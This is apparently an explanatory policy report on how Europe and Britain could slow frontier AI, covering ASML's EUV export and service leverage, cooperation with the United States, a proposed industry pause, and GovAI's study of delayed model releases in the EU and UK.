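The Dutch company ASML gives Europe its greatest influence over the world's future compute. ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print tiny patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Europe 2031's forecast already assumes that a shortage of lithography machines will slow the growth of compute.

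The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export these machines. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. At the end of June 2023 it published a rule requiring licences for some less advanced models as well, which took effect on 1 September. A similar rule could cover exports to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

Blocking new chipmaking machines would have little effect on AI research at first. Factories would keep using the machines they had, and a new machine takes months to install and test before it produces chips for sale. Making the chips and fitting them into servers takes several more months. AI laboratories might not notice a shortage for a year or more.

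Withholding service would work faster. EUV machines depend on spare parts, software and ASML's engineers. Without these, a factory's output would fall as machines broke down, perhaps within weeks or months, depending on its stock of parts and the skill of its own technicians. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines at TSMC remotely, a precaution in case China invaded Taiwan.

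Stopping the supply of new AI chips could, in the long term, have a far greater effect than closing Europe's data centres. The world's AI compute is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a year without new chips would leave the world with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Permanently switching off every AI chip in the EU and the UK would remove at most about 5% of the world's AI compute.

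That is an extreme case, because it would require almost every advanced chip factory to stop at once and companies to use up their stock of chips. Even then, laboratories would keep the chips they had installed, and their agents could look for ways to use them more efficiently.

The economic damage would be enormous, since the same factories make the processors in phones, computers and ordinary data centres. The United States could also retaliate by withholding parts that ASML needs, such as key parts of the EUV light source, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. The Dutch government would therefore probably not act without American support, except perhaps in an extreme emergency.

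Britain has no equivalent. The Cambridge company Arm designs processor technology that Nvidia and others use in their AI servers, but withholding new designs wouldn't affect the ones its customers already have.

### Working with the United States

The American government can give orders directly to the parent companies, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

Existing agreements wouldn't let a European government trigger such an order. The UK–US Data Access Agreement, signed in 2019 and in force since 2022, for example, lets British investigators request data directly from American technology companies, but only as evidence about serious crime. In an emergency, the British prime minister would have to persuade the White House to act.

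American cooperation would be easiest to get if the danger threatened both Europe and America. The White House might refuse to help if Europe wanted to stop research that America saw as vital to its competition with China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. That government is unlikely to be more willing to accept rules from Brussels.

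The companies might be more receptive. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to Soares. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, then said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to pace the technology. The companies could stop their own research faster than any government could make them, but each has reason to fear that a competitor would carry on.

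Britain also wants a wider agreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage", with a new global code to follow. China belongs to the G20, so the code could in principle cover research that an agreement with the United States alone would miss. But a general code would be little use in an emergency unless governments had also agreed what evidence would justify a halt and who would order it.

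### Would stricter rules cost Europe access to AI?

Developers can respond to European rules by releasing their models late in Europe or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most detailed study of how often this happens. GovAI compiled 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each release in Europe with the American one and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

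Of the releases GovAI examined, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases affected in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection rules about training on personal information. Other causes included a shortage of compute and poor support for local languages.

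The delays rarely affected the best models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model as soon as Americans could.

In an article opposing the government's clause on AI incidents, Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access. But that figure is an average over eight years, and delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market.

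The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but its data end before August 2026, so it can't show how companies will react to the Act's new enforcement powers. GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now threaten European access more than regulation does.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, thinks the risk of losing access to frontier models is still too high for Britain to require independent testing by law. He also said on 6 December 2026 that Britain couldn't slow the most advanced AI through domestic legislation (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

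Liam Byrne's reply is that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That depends on the same kind of market power that the EU uses, but the British economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer would give up much less by leaving the British market.

The GovAI figures give Byrne some support. Companies released 89% of their models in the EU without delay, even though the EU enforces data protection more strictly than Britain does. But data protection rules didn't require independent tests before release, and Reynolds may be right that requiring them would deter companies more. Britain could reduce that risk by adopting the same tests as the EU, so that developers had to pass them only once to sell in both markets.

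Reynolds and Byrne partly address different questions. Byrne discusses what companies may sell in Britain, while Reynolds also discusses research, which a laboratory in California can do without offering the result to British customers.
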